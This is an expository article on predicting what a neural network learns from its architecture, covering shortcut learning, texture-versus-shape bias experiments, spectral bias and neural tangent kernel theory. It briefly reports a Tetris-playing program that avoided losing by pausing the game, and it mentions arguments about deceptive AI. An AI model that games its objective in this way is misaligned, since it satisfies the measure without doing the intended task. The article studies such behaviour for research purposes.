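# Predicting What a Neural Network Will Learn from Its Architecture

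## What would it mean to predict what a network will learn?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the architecture: how many layers there are and of what kind, how they connect, and which activation function each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside those layers. A designer can therefore know the architecture in detail and still not know what the trained network will base its answers on. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, contrast this with engine design, where thermodynamics lets engineers simulate combustion before they build a costly prototype. There is no similarly comprehensive theory for judging an architecture before a costly training run.

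Suppose a training set has a thousand photographs labeled "cow" and a thousand labeled "no cow". Every cow stands on grass, and none of the other photographs shows any grass. The rule "answer 'cow' when the picture contains a cow" fits these data perfectly, but so does "answer 'cow' when the picture contains grass". Such training data are ambiguous, meaning that two or more rules fit them equally well but give different answers on some new inputs. Another thousand photographs of the same sort would not resolve the ambiguity. A photograph of a cow on a beach would, because only the first rule labels it "cow". It is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind that the training set did not contain.

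Training begins from an initialization, a set of random weights drawn from a distribution that the designers pick. The network labels some photographs, a loss function scores how wrong the labels are, and gradient descent shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the score:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Over many steps the network learns to compute features, which are properties of the input that it uses, such as a patch of green texture or a horned outline. No term in the formula favors cows over grass. Once a grass detector has brought the loss close to zero, the slope is close to zero too, so further steps barely move the weights toward detecting the outline. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes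 that the most common loss for classification encourages networks to stop learning early in this way. A network that has learned grass does well on new photographs taken in pastures, so it does generalize, but on beach photographs it generalizes in a way nobody intended.

Something close to this happens in practice. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave cow photographs to a commercial image tagger. It labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. These examples are anecdotal, but they also measured error rates on pictures from wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and fire when something moves. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of pictures taken on other days at those locations and 41% of pictures from nine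 new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate still more than doubled at new locations, so the wider scenery cannot be the whole cause of the increase.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one rule over another when both fit the training data. Geirhos and colleagues list four sources for it: the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization method. To illustrate the role of architecture, they trained a fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network could use location, shape, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location stopped matching the category.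 A convolutional network slides the same small filter across the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues say this design would have prevented the location shortcut, though elsewhere they say only that convolution makes location harder to use. This is about the simplest kind of prediction from architecture, since it rules out location but leaves both shape and pixel count possible.

### Why some bias is always at work

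David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s rule out a learner that has no inductive bias and simply follows the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain them with bowls of oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls, and each is either tasty or not. A learner has tasted six. Of the remaining two, both could be tasty, only the first, only the second, or neither. Whatever the learner guesses, it is right about both bowls in one of these four cases, right about one bowl in two cases, and wrong about both in one, so its error averaged over the four cases is one half. The same is true of a learner that always bets against the pattern so far.

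The averaging gives every possible labeling equal weight, and critics have objected that this amounts to assuming a universe in which nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the objection and keep a weaker statement that doesn't need equal weights. It says that any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. So no such learner succeeds everywhere, and each therefore has a bias.

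In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that he ever recommended the uniform average as a description of the world. He puts more weight on a formula behind the theorems, which calculates a learner's performance from two lists of numbers. One list describes the learner, with an entry for every function it might face, and the other gives the probability of each function in the world. Performance is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, so it depends on how well the learner matches the world. Pointing out that the real world is not uniform does not justify any particular algorithm; one has to say how it is not uniform.

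In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) try to describe the structure of real data using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. The chance that a random string can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k), which for ten bits is about 1 in 500, but labels in real datasets compress heavily. The group also rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and fed them to convolutional networks built for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure, the group could still prove that the networks would generalize. Part of the bias that makes networks useful therefore seems to be common to many designs. This is useful to engineers, but a bias that all architectures share can't help predict how one will learn differently from another.

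### What a forecaster can know beforehand

Predictions differ in how much information they use. The minimum is the architecture, which consists of the layers, the connections and the activation functions. The architecture determines what a network can compute and what it can compute efficiently, whatever the weights turn out to be. The point about convolution and location relied only on the architecture.

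Next comes the architecture together with its initialization. Knowing the distribution of starting weights, a researcher can build as many untrained networks as she likes and examine them, or work out their average behavior on paper. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already give higher probability to simple number sequences. Another tool at this level is the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another:

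K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where f(x) is the output on input x and the slopes are taken at the starting weights. In the cow example it measures whether a step on a pasture photograph moves the answer more for an empty meadow or for a cow on a beach. The starting scale matters as well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, repeat an experiment in which a small network with its output scaled down rebuilt its features around the task, while the same network with its output scaled up barely changed them. The diagram of layers was identical in both runs.

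A forecaster may also have statistics of the data, such as how many examples there are, how often grass and cows appear together, and how noisy the labels are. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses such statistics to calculate the dataset size at which a network should switch from a simple feature to a more complex one. The calculated switch is sharp, but trained networks switched gradually around that size because a real network can use both features at once.

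The richest information comes from already trained models that are smaller or weaker than the one in question. Developers forecast a large model's loss by training small models, fitting a curve to their losses, and extending it. Simon and colleagues report that no theory can yet robustly derive the steepness of that curve from the dataset and the architecture, so developers have to measure it with the small models. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) instead starts from an existing model and a dataset planned for its further training. The method condenses the dataset into a pattern of internal activity, adds that pattern to the model's own activity while the model handles test inputs, and looks for unwanted behavior, without running the training.

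*Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026) covers 23,788 training runs and predicts their final accuracy from the first few passes through the data, with most of the predictive power available after a single pass. This could save a lot of money on bad runs. But the method only works once training has begun, and it predicts accuracy without showing whether the network has learned to recognize cows or grass.

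### What there is to forecast

The difference between how well a network performs and what it learns matters throughout this subject. A cow detector and a grass detector have the same loss on the ambiguous photographs, so even a perfect forecast of the loss would not distinguish them. Forecasts of what a network learns have to predict something other than loss, and they get harder as they cover more of the network's behavior.

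The easiest thing to predict is the order of learning, meaning which parts of the task the network picks up early and which late. A researcher can check this prediction on the training data. For simplified networks with no nonlinear steps, researchers can compute the order exactly under suitable starting conditions, and these networks learn the strongest correlations between input and output first.

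It is harder to predict which feature the network will end up preferring when several would work. The order of learning does not determine this, because a network may learn grass early and the outline later, then rely on either. To find out, an experimenter needs to test the network on pictures in which the features conflict. The best-known finding of this kind is that many image classifiers rely more on an object's texture than on its shape.

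It is harder still to predict the rule that the network applies to new inputs in general. Someone who knows that the network gives grass more weight than outline still does not know how it will classify a cow on sand among a few green tufts, a horse in a meadow, or a green carpet. The range of inputs is vast, and a rule can give strange results on some of them. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that label abstract patterns "guitar" with high certainty, along with many images that look like noise to a person.

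The hardest target to predict is the learned objective, which applies to systems that act and is the goal that best explains what a trained model pursues across situations. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program trained to play Tetris that avoided losing by pausing the game. The pause is consistent with an objective of not losing, of keeping the current score, or of something narrower about that one screen. Only the program's behavior in other situations could distinguish these objectives, and the number of candidates may be unlimited.

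### What makes a forecast count

A prediction of what a network will learn deserves credit if it was made before training began, could have been proved wrong by the results, and is more accurate than a guess that ignores the architecture.

Fixing it in advance takes discipline, because training involves many settings, and a researcher who tries enough of them will find one that gives the hoped-for result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends that researchers state beforehand which settings they will try, and that they preregister their studies by publishing their hypotheses, experiments and analysis plans before running anything. Several workshops at major machine learning conferences have tried preregistration.

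A prediction should be specific enough that an experiment could prove it wrong, such as "this network will label at least 80% of empty meadows 'cow'." Almost any experimental result would be consistent with "this architecture encourages shortcuts." *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) discusses a similar case, the hypothesis that a network contains neurons selective for particular features. An experiment could refute this hypothesis, but finding a few such neurons is weak evidence for it unless we know how many would appear by chance. A stronger version specifies an intervention, such as silencing those neurons, and how much accuracy should drop as a result.

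People most easily forget the condition that a forecast must be compared with an ignorant guess. Suppose a theorist forecasts whether each of five architectures will learn grass or outline, and gets all five right. If both outcomes were equally likely each time, the chance of doing this by luck would be one in 32. But if nine networks in ten learn grass whatever their design, someone who knows nothing about architecture and answers "grass" five times has a 59% chance of getting all five right. This is a realistic concern because Simon and colleagues collect evidence that very different designs often behave alike. For example, convolutional networks and transformers, the attention-based architecture behind today's language models, perform about equally well on images when computing power, data and training recipe match. The most telling forecast therefore names two architectures, gives them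 the same data, and states how the results will differ.

Explanations found after an experiment count for less than predictions because they are so easy to find. Someone can explain a network's use of grass by pointing out that convolutional filters respond to small patches of color and texture, or its use of the outline by pointing out that deeper layers assemble patches into large shapes. Both remarks are true of the same architecture. Because an explanation was available for either result, the actual result doesn't support the one given. *Reproducibility* (2025) calls this postdiction, a form of hindsight bias that leads to overconfidence and false positives when researchers present postdictions as predictions. Current theory is open to this criticism because, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it often fails to specify in advance when networks will generalize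 or stay reliable.

A theory can still gain some support from explaining a known result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when its makers built the theory to fit it. Philosophers still argue over whether and why this holds. Many of them think it matters less when the evidence was found than whether it was used to build the theory. By that test, a derivation that used no experimental results could earn some credit even for a fact that everyone already knew.

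*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes a different distinction, between narrow explanations made to fit one surprising result and broad theories that such a result helps to refine. Its example of the more valuable kind is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. This finding led theorists to revise their general account of how model size affects error. A story about grass and small filters could be valuable in the same way. If it is right, larger filters should shift a network toward the outline, and someone can predict the size of that shift before training one.

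## Did architecture make image classifiers prefer texture to shape?

For most of the 2010s the standard image classifier was the convolutional network. Its basic operation uses a filter, a small grid of weights that is often three by three. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, then moves the filter along and repeats:

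y(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

Here x is the image, y(i, j) is the output at one position, and the sum runs over the nine places (a, b) in the filter. Each output depends only on nine neighboring pixels. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to fur responds to it anywhere in the image. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so a unit's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, grows with depth. It is five pixels wide after two such layers and seven after three. Most networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the receptive field grow faster. In a deep network, it can cover the whole image.

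One could expect this design to favor either shape or texture. The usual expectation was that deeper layers assemble edges into whole shapes. But a texture is a pattern whose statistics stay the same across a region, and a small filter applied everywhere measures such statistics well. Recognizing an outline requires relating distant parts of the image, which takes many layers.

### The cue-conflict experiment

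In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested these two expectations against each other, using four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, covering the same 16 categories. All four networks classified every picture correctly. The researchers then used style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagreed. One image had the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, labeled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

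Ten people saw the same images for a fraction of a second each and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, in the notation of *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), is

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

where N(shape) counts the answers that match the shape category and N(texture) those that match the texture category. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

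Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This left most outlines recognizable but made the surface patterns useless for telling categories apart. After training on the stylized images, ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, even though its weights had already been trained on ordinary ImageNet. They concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data".

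The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so nobody could have predicted from the architecture alone which would score 22% and which 81%. Still, stylized training is a crude test of preference, because it makes texture useless and any network that learns the task has to use something else. The result shows that ResNet-50 can rely on shape, but not which cue its architecture favors when both would work.

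### Cropping, blur and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, came closer to testing preference. They trained networks on images with conflicting cues, once with the shape as the correct label and once with the texture, and compared how much data and time each task needed. The cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters built out of many copies of a small letter, so both cues are letters and differ only in scale. ResNet-50 and an older network, AlexNet, learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letters than the small ones. If convolution made texture easier to learn, the small letters should have been easier.

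They traced much of the texture bias to augmentation, which randomly alters training images to add variety. The standard recipe cuts out a random part of each photograph, as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. Such a crop may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Cropping from the center instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other networks gained roughly 5 to 9 points. With random crops again, adding color distortion, blur and noise brought ResNet-50 to 36.1%. Also keeping at least 64% of each picture brought it to 48.7%, and stronger augmentation with longer training brought it to 62.2%. Over the same steps, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

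Changes to the architecture had much smaller effects. Hermann and colleagues found a shape bias of 20.2% in a version of ResNet-50 that used attention in place of convolution, against 23.2% in the ordinary version. An attention layer combines information from different positions, using weights that depend on their content. This version limited attention to a seven-by-seven neighborhood around each position, so its layers were still local. Three networks designed to resemble the visual system of primates scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

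They also found that a texture-biased network contains more information about shape than its answers suggest. A simple classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 identified the shape category of conflict images 66% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. The local filters had evidently captured a good deal of information about shape, and some of it was lost in the step just before the network's final decision.

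### The expectation about transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and can combine information from all of them starting in the first layer. If small filters caused texture bias, transformers should have less of it, and early measurements suggested they did. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a higher shape bias for a transformer with 22 million weights than for ResNet-50, which has 23 million. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports the same ordering. Patch size also seemed to matter. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), transformers with 32-pixel patches classified more conflict images by shape than those with 16-pixel patches, although they did worse on ordinary photographs.

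The networks in these comparisons differ in more than architecture, because transformers are usually trained with heavier data augmentation than the older convolutional networks were. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) makes a fairer comparison by using ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network. The transformers still had a higher shape bias, but the gap was marginal when both kinds of network were trained with CLIP, a method that matches images to their captions.

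### Removing one cue at a time

All of these shape-bias scores depend on the conflict images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in the conflict-image design.

One flaw is that the texture cue contains more than texture. For many man-made objects, the original texture images showed copies of the object side by side, such as a sheet of small bottles for "bottle texture". Style transfer carries colors and pieces of outline from these images into the new picture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* collects further examples. Another flaw is that the texture fills the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up evidence from all positions, so the texture category gets a larger share of the evidence. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes,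 which may have biased them toward shape.

Burgert and colleagues also object to the forced choice between cues. A network may depend heavily on one cue in ordinary photographs and still classify by a more conspicuous one when the two conflict.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a six-by-six grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed color by converting the pictures to gray. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from an alphabetical list of words. The table gives retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy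 on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80% | 22% | 76% | 86% |
| ConvMixer | 92% | 44% | 82% | 89% |
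| ViT (transformer) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 remained fairly accurate without texture or without the overall layout, but its accuracy fell sharply when the pieces became small. Burgert and colleagues infer that it relies mainly on local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel. With a modern training recipe, which used longer training and stronger augmentation, the same architecture kept 62% instead of 28%. The ViT transformer kept 64%, about the same as the retrained ResNet-50. Two other transformers, DeiT and CLIP ViT, did better, but all three transformers have more than three times as many weights as ResNet-50.

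EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and ConvMixer, all convolutional, stayed strongly dependent on local shape despite modern training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that these networks' architecture or limited capacity may be responsible. Size can't be the whole explanation, since EfficientNet has 30 million weights and ResNet-50 has about 26 million. Architecture does seem to have some effect here, but it could not have been predicted from the presence of small filters, because ConvNeXtV2 is convolutional too.

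The comparison between cues is less reliable than the comparison between networks. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. If a network's accuracy falls more under shuffling than under smoothing, the reason may simply be that shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture. Shuffling also creates artificial lines where the pieces meet. In a control with an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on intact pictures with only the lines added and 7% on shuffled ones. The lines alone therefore do considerable harm, although shuffling clearly adds to it.

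A second experiment gives the clearest evidence about training data. Burgert and colleagues kept the ResNet-50 architecture and varied the kind of image. On five sets of everyday photographs, disrupting local shape hurt performance most, and reducing texture had little effect. Networks trained on medical images depended more on color, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to texture, which makes sense for classes such as farmland that have no characteristic outline. A forecaster who knew only that the network was a ResNet-50 could not have predicted which of these three cues would matter most, but one who had also seen the images might have.

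### A prediction that failed

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied images that an algorithm distorts heavily while ensuring that one particular network still labels them correctly. The distortion soon destroys the original texture statistics, but some of the edges survive. Citing earlier work that suggested transformers prefer shape, Borji predicted that a transformer would use the surviving edges better than a second convolutional network would.

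The prediction was wrong. On images distorted for one convolutional network, the transformer retained less of its normal accuracy than the other convolutional network did. The difference was 0.08 to 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1, across all five distortion sizes that Borji compared.

The faulty step in the reasoning is harder to identify. Borji took the transformer's shape preference from papers about larger models and did not measure it. This transformer had only 1.8 million weights and had learned from images 32 pixels wide. The distortion also pushes the first network toward the right label, and another convolutional network may respond to it for reasons unrelated to edges. The failure is therefore evidence against forecasting from "transformers prefer shape", at least when nobody has checked the transformer's preference, but it is weaker evidence about the way large transformers process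 images.

### Do the two kinds of test measure the same thing?

Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, compared the two approaches on 43 networks. They made one version of each picture that keeps edges and smooths away surfaces, and another built from 32 irregular cells, each filled with a random piece of the original. A network's accuracy on the two versions gives a shape score without putting shape and texture in conflict. This score ranked the networks in a similar order to the conflict images, with a rank correlation of 0.905, where 1 means identical order. When square pieces replaced the irregular cells, the correlation dropped to 0.268. Transformers also cut images into squares, and earlier work had found them resilient to this kind of shuffling, so a square grid may not be an equally fair test for all designs.

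As a group, the convolutional networks still relied more on texture than the transformers did. But ConvNeXt scored 0.563, above the transformer ViT-B/16 at 0.528. The scores are relative to the average of the networks in the study, so they can't show whether a network prefers shape or texture in absolute terms.

The two studies disagree more sharply on raw accuracy. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, got 85% on the pictures that kept texture and 33% on those that kept shape. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the standard ResNet-50 did far worse after losing local shape than after losing texture, even though the irregular cells were on average about as large as the pieces in the six-by-six grid. The two groups tested different networks and scored answers differently, but part of the reversal is probably because Heinert and colleagues smoothed away surface detail much more thoroughly.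 Conflict tests and suppression tests can thus agree well on which of two networks uses more shape, but they do not yet agree on whether a given network uses more shape than texture. The title "not biased towards texture" therefore claims more than the suppression results can support.

Recognizing shape can also mean either detecting local contours or recognizing how parts are arranged. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, generated pairs of pictures, such as a wolf and an elephant, by arranging the same 16 square pieces in two ways. A network gets credit only if it labels both pictures correctly, so it has to use the arrangement. Across 86 networks, this score had a correlation of 0.64 with the shape bias from conflict images, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Stylized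 training greatly raised the conflict score but barely raised the anagram score. The jump from 22% to 81% may therefore mean that the network learned to use local contours instead of surface patterns, without learning much about how the parts fit together.

### What the small filters did predict

We can make firm predictions from an architecture when it enforces locality. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are limited to a small square of the image. With squares nine pixels wide, a BagNet still put the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, against 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. This result led Geirhos and colleagues to suspect that ImageNet favors texture. On stylized images, a BagNet with the same limit scored only 10.0%, against 79.0% for the full network. Doshi and colleagues found that BagNets performed near chance on the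 anagrams. These failures were predictable from the architecture, because no setting of the weights lets such a network compare distant parts of a picture.

In an ordinary deep network, locality is only a tendency. The standard ResNet-50 did depend on small structures, as the argument from small filters suggests, but training changed how much. It was a mistake to infer a preference for texture from this dependence, because an ear's outline can fit inside a small receptive field just as a patch of fur can. The training images largely determine which of them is worth learning. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, January 2026) still described CNNs' texture bias as "inherent to their convolutional architecture", although a ResNet-50 with an unchanged architecture had scored 81% for shape seven years earlier.

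Experiments by Sawada and colleagues give some support to the idea that a wider view moves a network toward outlines. They compared an ordinary convolutional network with one whose filters sampled pixels three steps apart, so that each filter covered a larger area. The wider filters raised accuracy on sketches from 54.5% to 57.6% and on silhouettes from 92.9% to 95.0%. On dog breeds, which often differ in their coats, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 45.0%. They also tried widening only the pooling steps, which keep the largest value in each neighborhood, and left the trained filters unchanged. Accuracy on dog breeds fell to 58.7%, and accuracy on sketches fell slightly too. The widening reduced the use of fine detail more than it improved the use of shape, and nobody had calculated the size of either effect in advance.

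Transformers lack the restriction because attention can connect distant patches from the first layer, but the design does not force a network to use those connections. Doshi and colleagues tested two networks with the ViT-B/16 design and nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. The one trained on labeled photographs got 23.6% of the anagram pairs right, and the one trained to match images with text got 77.8%.

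## Can an untrained network show which patterns it will learn first?

Sawada and colleagues had to train their network to find out how much widening its filters would change its use of shape. Researchers can answer some simpler questions without training. They take a network with its random initial weights and calculate which parts of a task it will fit early, which it will fit late, and which it will probably get wrong on new inputs. This work grew out of an observation about waves.

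### Slow waves come first

A sine wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls over a given range, and adding up enough waves of different frequencies can reproduce almost any curve. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 units on the sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network saw 200 evenly spaced points of the curve and used the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. During training, the researchers measured how much of each wave had appeared in the network's output. The low-frequency waves appeared first, even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest and the high-frequency waves accounted for most of the error.

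They named this effect spectral bias. Frequency here is a property of the function from inputs to answers, so it has little to do with fine detail in a picture. A rule that responds to the texture of fur can be a low-frequency function if small changes to the picture rarely change the answer. Some arguments about deceptive AI rely on spectral bias, but frequency is much harder to define for a model's honesty than for a curve.

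In a test on handwritten digits, Rahaman and colleagues added a wave to the correct answers as noise. The network fitted a slow wave along with the digits and did worse on new images. With a fast wave, the error on new images fell early in training and then rose again. At the low point, the network had learned to tell the digits apart but had not yet fitted the noise, so stopping there would have given a good classifier.

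Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found that networks, including the large convolutional network VGG16, often learn low frequencies first on photographs too. Many standard iterative methods for solving equations on a computer do the opposite and remove high-frequency errors first. Xu and colleagues attribute the networks' order to the smoothness of common activation functions. They use this order to explain why networks generalize badly on parity, the task of saying whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so parity varies as fast as a function of such strings can.

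The initial weights matter as well as the activation function. *How You Start Matters for Generalization* (2022) compares networks with ReLU, bell-shaped and sine-shaped activation functions on a sum of six waves. All of them learned the low-frequency waves first, but how soon they learned the higher-frequency ones depended on both the activation function and the initialization. The paper attributes the good generalization of ReLU networks to their usual random initial weights, which already produce a function made mostly of low frequencies. Predicting more than the order therefore requires knowing how the weights are initialized.

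### How the kernel sets the order

The wave experiments give an order but no timetable. One can calculate both by assuming that training moves each weight only slightly. The network's output is then close to a straight-line function of its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ denotes the initial weights, and ∇f(x; θ₀) contains the slope of the output on input x with respect to each weight. The simplification is that these slopes keep their initial values throughout training. The output can still depend on x in a complicated way.

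Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on the training examples. Gradient descent then changes the weights by −η times the sum, over all examples, of each example's error multiplied by its slope. Putting this change into the formula above gives the change in the output on any input x:

Δf(x) = −η Σ K(x, xⱼ) · (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

The sum runs over the training examples xⱼ with correct answers yⱼ, and K is again the neural tangent kernel, the product of the two inputs' slopes. The weights no longer appear, so anyone who knows the kernel can follow all of training.

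A small example shows why a network learns slowly varying patterns first. Suppose ten training inputs lie around a circle, and the kernel is 1 between an input and itself, 0.5 between neighbors and 0 otherwise. If the network's output is too high by 1 at every input, the correction at each input is η times 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. If the output is alternately too high and too low by 1, the neighbors' corrections have the opposite sign, so the factor is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and the error never shrinks. Errors with one, two, three and four waves around the circle have factors of 1.81, 1.31, 0.69 and 0.19. With η = 0.1, the constant error halves in about three steps, while the error with four waves needs about 36.

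These patterns all keep their shape while they shrink. Such patterns are the kernel's eigenfunctions, and their factors are the eigenvalues. In symbols, an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ satisfies

Σ K(x, xⱼ) φ(xⱼ) = λ φ(x)

Any error on the training set is a sum of eigenfunctions. One step multiplies the part that lies along φᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ and leaves the other parts alone, so after t small steps

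errorᵢ(t) = errorᵢ(0) · e^(−ηλᵢt)

An eigenfunction with a tenth of the eigenvalue of another therefore takes ten times as long to fit. In the example, the large eigenvalues belong to slow waves because the kernel is largest between nearby inputs.

The slopes would be of little use for prediction if they changed as soon as training began. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) proved that they stay fixed in fully connected networks in the limit of infinitely wide layers. The kernel of a small network varies with its random initialization, but in this limit it approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. Training leaves this function unchanged. The activity of each hidden unit changes less and less as the layers widen, but there are so many units that the output can still change a great deal.

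Researchers call this kind of training lazy because the hidden layers end up computing almost the same things as at the start. Simon (2021) reports in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* that results for infinitely wide layers usually begin to hold at widths in the hundreds.

The exponential formula also explains the dip in the digit experiment. If the true answers lie mostly along eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues and the noise mostly along those with small ones, the network fits the true answers before it fits the noise. Jacot and colleagues give this as a theoretical reason for stopping training early.

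### How far a limited number of examples goes

Fitting the training inputs quickly is no guarantee of being right about new ones. To calculate the second, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, consider a lazy network trained until it fits every example exactly. This is equivalent to an older statistical method, kernel regression. They define the learnability of a function φ as the average, over all inputs the task might present, of φ(x) times the output of a network that has learned from examples of φ. With φ scaled so that its mean square is 1, an eigenfunction's learnability is 0 if the network has learned nothing of it and 1 if the network has learned it perfectly. The result is

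learnability of φᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + k)

where the eigenvalues now come from an average over all possible inputs instead of a sum over the training inputs. The number k is the same for every eigenfunction. With no regularization, which is any extra penalty that discourages a close fit, k takes the value that makes the learnabilities add up to n, the number of training examples:

Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + k) = n

So k works as a threshold. An eigenfunction whose eigenvalue equals k is half learned, and more examples lower k.

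Suppose a network's kernel has ten eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 1 and a hundred with eigenvalue 0.01. With k = 0.01, each of the ten has a learnability of 1/1.01, or 99%, and each of the hundred has a learnability of 0.01/0.02, or 50%. The learnabilities sum to 9.9 + 50 = 59.9, so these values apply to a training set of about 60 examples. Solving the equation for training sets of other sizes gives the following values.

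| Training examples | k | Learnability, eigenvalue 1 | Learnability, eigenvalue 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 73% | 3% |
| 60 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 99.9% | 90% |

The second group also takes 100 times as long to fit. A network trained only briefly, or on only a few examples, will learn the first group and almost nothing else.

A learnability of 50% leaves more error than the figure suggests. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also give a formula for the squared error on new inputs, which includes the variation caused by the random choice of examples. With 60 examples, the error on a task that consists of one function from the second group is about 60% of the error from always answering zero, compared with about 0.02% for a function from the first group.

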